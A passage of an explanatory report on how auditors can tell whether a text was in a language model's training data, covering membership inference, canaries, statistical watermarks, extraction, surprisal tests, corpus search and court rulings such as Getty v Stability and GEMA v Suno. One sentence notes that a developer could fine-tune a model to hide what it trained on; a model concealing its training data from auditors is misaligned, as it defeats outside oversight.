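2. The rate that matters concerns this particular text and the models that the developer could have trained without it. The researchers imagine a developer who collects a dataset that includes the text, then tosses a coin to decide whether to drop it before training.
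3. Outsiders cannot observe those other models. They know neither the rest of the dataset nor the exact training procedure, and retraining would be too expensive even if they did.
4. The substitutes that researchers have tried do not give the right rate.
5. Nobody can therefore say how often the attack would accuse a developer falsely.

The fourth step needs the most support, since researchers have tried several substitutes for it. The most common is to measure false positives on newer texts, which introduces differences in date and topic. It also tests only one model on other texts, although the auditor needs to know how other models trained without the text in question would behave on it. Suppose half of all models trained without a certain article have a loss of 0 on it and the other half have a loss of 1, while the loss on every other unseen article is always 1. An auditor who flags any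 loss below 0.5 will find no false positives among the other articles, but will have a 50 percent chance of falsely accusing a model that was trained without this one.

Texts from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but comparing them only helps someone whose text appeared in those weeks. The stated cutoff may also be wrong. A developer might have collected a newspaper's website a year before the cutoff, in which case the test would examine articles the model never trained on, even though older ones were in its training data. A recent article has also had little time to spread across the web, so the model is less likely to have memorized it.

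An author could instead compare a published text with unpublished drafts. The final version is usually more polished than a draft, so a model might predict it better without having trained on it. Other people also write about the published version. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". Even if a developer removed every excerpt of the books from its training data, the model would still predict the real text better than a version about Leo Osborne, because it would have trained on encyclopedia entries, reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter. For the same reason, a chatbot's ability to summarize a novel does not show that it trained on the novel, although some authors have cited this ability in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

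The argument is convincing that a low loss does not prove a model was trained on a text, but a test with an unknown error rate can still be useful. Zhang, Das and colleagues accept using membership inference to choose which outputs to check more closely, and in experiments where researchers control the training data. Their objection also applies to matched comparisons that use newer books as controls, but it is weaker when the margin is large.

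### Evidence with a calculable error rate

Zhang, Das and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence. One is a random canary, a meaningless string hidden in a web page's code. The auditor can calculate the chance that it ranks high by luck. A canary also avoids the problem with published drafts, because people don't write reviews or fan fiction about it.

A publisher can also put a hidden statistical signal in its text. Its writing software can slightly favour words from a randomly chosen part of the vocabulary, and a model trained on enough of this text comes to favour the same words. In one example, a passage contains 28 of the favoured tokens when about 9 would be expected by chance. The probability of this happening by chance is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. Zhang, Das and colleagues report that such signals are detectable when as little as 5 percent of the training text carries them. For a model like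 Llama 3, however, 5 percent would be 750 billion tokens, far more than any single publisher has. The method seems more practical for detecting whether a text was used in fine-tuning, where the datasets are much smaller.

They also accept the extraction of a long passage. If all plausible continuations of a prompt were equally likely, the false-positive rate would be at most roughly

number of prompts tried / number of plausible continuations

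Suppose a writer had only two equally plausible choices at each of 50 tokens. There would be 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible continuations, and an auditor who tried a million prompts would have about a one in a billion chance of a false match. This explains why long matches are good evidence, but it doesn't give an exact error rate, because real continuations are not equally likely and nobody can count the plausible ones. Like a watermark or a canary, a match does not show where the developer got the text.

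### Filling in surprising words

Many commercial chatbots return only text and tend not to continue a document word for word, which makes both loss and the prefix test hard to use. Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, tested whether such models can fill in words that are hard to guess. They measured how surprising a word is by

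surprisal = −log P(word | context)

The researchers blanked out one surprising word at a time and asked the model under test to supply it. They judged how surprising a word was by its probability under BERT, a model with only 110 million parameters, because small models memorize less. In one example, a narrator sits "perfectly still with our radar humming", and few readers would guess "radar" if it were missing. The researchers counted a passage as memorized if the model under test got at least two such words right.

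The researchers tried this on 8,000 excerpts, about half from popular books and half from books published in 2023, after the models' cutoffs. When the missing words were characters' names, GPT-4 passed the test on 75 percent of the excerpts from popular books, and 82 percent of the excerpts it passed on came from those books. With a version of the prefix test that allowed inexact matches, that 82 percent fell to 57 percent, not much better than guessing. Llama 2 70B did worse, passing on only 7 percent of the popular excerpts when the researchers picked surprising words by how many likelier alternatives each had.

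Since the two groups were about equal in size, the 82 percent means that GPT-4 also passed the test on roughly one in six excerpts from the new books. That false positive rate is far too high to support an accusation based on one excerpt. The comparison also has the date problem, and the two groups of books differ in fame. A model can learn the names in a popular novel from reviews and summaries. An unusual choice of an ordinary word, such as "radar", is better evidence of exposure to the text itself, because a summary would rarely include it.

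### Searching the training data

When the training data are public, an auditor can search them directly. The search engine infini-gram does this with a suffix array, a list of positions in the text sorted alphabetically by the text that starts at each one. Some deduplication software uses the same kind of list. All occurrences of a phrase are next to one another in the list, so the software only has to find the first and last. Each comparison halves the part of the list left to search, so finding each one takes about 40 comparisons in a corpus of a trillion tokens. Their positions in the list then give the number of occurrences.

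OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, uses infini-gram to check the answers of the institute's OLMo models. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the more distinctive ones, and shows the user the documents that contain them.

Finding a model's output in a training document shows that the text was in the corpus, but not that the model learned it from that document. If a search finds no match, the corpus may still contain near-duplicates.

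Few developers allow even the simple search. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, looked at the main models of 30 developers as of September 2024. They checked whether each developer had disclosed how much of the public test data behind its reported scores was also in the training data. Without this information, readers can't tell whether a high score reflects memorized answers. GPT-4, for example, solved ten out of ten programming problems from before 2021 but none of the more recent ones it was tested on.

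Nine of the 30 developers disclosed enough about the overlap between their training data and test questions. The Allen Institute for AI, EleutherAI, Together AI and BigCode published their training data. OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, Writer and Apple published an analysis of the overlap or described how they filtered it out. Google gave too little detail about its method, and the other 20 published no analysis. The standard was low, because the survey did not assess the quality of a developer's method. Practice may have changed since 2024. For instance, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5 discusses test questions that its filters missed.

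Outsiders can sometimes detect overlap between a model's training data and a test without access to the training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues describe a method by Oren and colleagues that uses the order of the questions in a test file. A model that has memorized the file may give the published order a higher probability than shuffled versions. If the published order was random, it works like a canary, because every other order is an equally good comparison. The method requires token probabilities and works only if the model trained on the file often enough to memorize the order. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues warn that a developer could fine-tune a model to avoid revealing its training data.

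### When a model no longer recites a text

In its lawsuit against OpenAI, the New York Times submitted 100 articles that it said GPT-4 had memorized, with near-verbatim outputs as evidence. Ravichander and colleagues report that by May 2024 the same prompts no longer produced exact copies. They suspect that OpenAI had trained the models further or filtered their outputs.

The researchers then tested whether GPT-4 could guess surprising words in these articles and in 100 CNN articles from after its stated cutoff. Based on their reported figures, GPT-4 passed the test for 44 of the Times articles and about 24 of the CNN ones. After they removed words that two smaller models could guess, it passed for 14 and about 6. GPT-4 may therefore have retained some of the Times text after it stopped reciting it, but the difference could also come from the articles' dates or the outlets' styles.

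A model's failure to recite a text is not evidence that the text is absent from its training data or its weights. The auditor may have used the wrong prompt or made too few attempts, or a filter may have blocked the output. Fine-tuning can also restore recall that a developer has suppressed.

An auditor who has the token probabilities can run a better test of removal by comparing the text's probability with that of similar text the model has never seen. If the supposedly removed text is still much more probable, the removal was incomplete. If it is not, any remaining trace is too weak for that test to find. The clearest evidence of removal is a model trained from scratch on data that the auditor has searched for the text. The retraining experiments by Liu and colleagues showed that even such a model may still be able to produce the text.

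### What common observations support

| Observation | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| A legible stock-photo watermark on a new picture | The model trained on many pictures with that mark | The rest of the picture is a copy, or the developer took pictures from the agency's own website |
| A license or other boilerplate | The training data contained that standard text, probably many times | The model trained on a particular document that includes it, or can recite rare text |
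| A planted random string, recited or ranked far above its alternatives | The model trained on text that carried the string, with a calculable chance of error | The developer collected it from a particular website, or the model memorized the text around it |
| A long, distinctive passage that was not in the prompt | The model memorized the passage, and the training data contained it or a close copy | The model trained on a particular copy, or memorized the rest of the work |
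| No recitation | These prompts, with this number of attempts, did not produce the text | The text was not in the training data, or the developer has removed it from the model |

The entries assume that the model had no web search and that the user did not supply the material. If a string has spread to many pages, as the BIG-bench canary has, a model's ability to reproduce it is weaker evidence that the training data included the document in which someone first planted it.

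### How courts have read the evidence

In the main European cases about pictures and music, the courts did not have to infer from a model's outputs whether the works were in its training data. Stability did not contest that it had trained on some of Getty's pictures, and the music-generation company Suno accepted that the songs in dispute were in its training data. The parties disagreed about whether the trained models contain copies of the works.

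In the Getty case, Smith found that Stable Diffusion's weights are not an "infringing copy" under UK law because, in her view, they never contained a copy. She rejected Getty's argument that a model can be an infringing copy because its developer copied pictures to make it, even if the model itself never contained one. In an earlier case, a memory chip had counted as an infringing copy only while it held copied data, and Smith concluded that an infringing copy must contain a copy at some point.

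Both sides agreed that the weights do not store the visual information in Getty's works, so Smith did not have to decide whether a model contains a picture that it can reproduce. Her ruling gives little guidance on the hundred or so pictures that researchers had extracted from version 1.4. The watermark experiments were not relevant to this point either, because Getty used them mainly for its trade mark claim.

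In December 2025, Getty got permission to appeal. Tobitt (2025) reports that the judge who granted it saw "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" in the question under appeal. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* discusses the case, which the Court of Appeal was due to hear in November 2026.

In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court I reached the opposite result on song lyrics, ruling for the music collecting society GEMA against OpenAI. According to RAUE (2026), GEMA's law firm in its later case against Suno, the court held that a model's memorization of lyrics can amount to reproduction under copyright law. The lyrics had appeared in ChatGPT's outputs. The OpenAI case is under appeal, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

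In July 2026, the Munich Regional Court I (2026) largely ruled for GEMA again, this time against Suno over the music of six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". GEMA's staff and lawyers had entered each song's lyrics, title and style, but nothing about melody, harmony or rhythm. The court found that the songs were "reproducibly contained" in two versions of Suno's model, citing computer science research on extraction. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) explains that Suno had blamed the similarity on GEMA's complex prompting. The court considered the prompts simple and open-ended, and held that the model and its memorized data had determined the music. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court also compared the model to a JPEG picture or an MP3 recording, which lose some detail but are still copies. The judgment is not final.

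GEMA's prompts contained only words, so the melodies could not have come from the prompts, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. The lyrics did constrain the rhythm a little, since GEMA accepted that they influence which syllables are stressed. GEMA also chose the clearest examples from many attempts. It entered the same prompt 4 times for the refrain of "Mambo No. 5" but 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", and Suno makes two recordings each time. Choosing the best of some 350 recordings makes a chance resemblance more likely, although chance is a poor explanation for a long, distinctive melody. Entering the lyrics of songs released after Suno's training would have shown how often it produces the real tune without having been trained on it.

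The EU's highest court is also deciding a case in which the Hungarian publisher Like Company is suing Google over Gemini. Bristows expects the court to consider memorization. An adviser to the court has suggested Google could be liable for responses that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

US courts have not yet decided whether a model is a copy of the works it has memorized. Lemley and Cooper predict that they will take a functional approach and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if it is straightforward to extract that work. They call this the most likely outcome under current law but an unsatisfying one as policy. (Lemley has represented the defendants in several AI copyright cases, though he had no clients on the subject when the article appeared.)

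Under this test, Llama 3.1 70B would probably contain a copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, which researchers extracted almost in full, but not one of *Sandman Slim*. *The Da Vinci Code* is harder to classify. Most of it left a detectable trace in the model, but users could recover only a small part by sampling. A court would have to decide how much effort still counts as straightforward.
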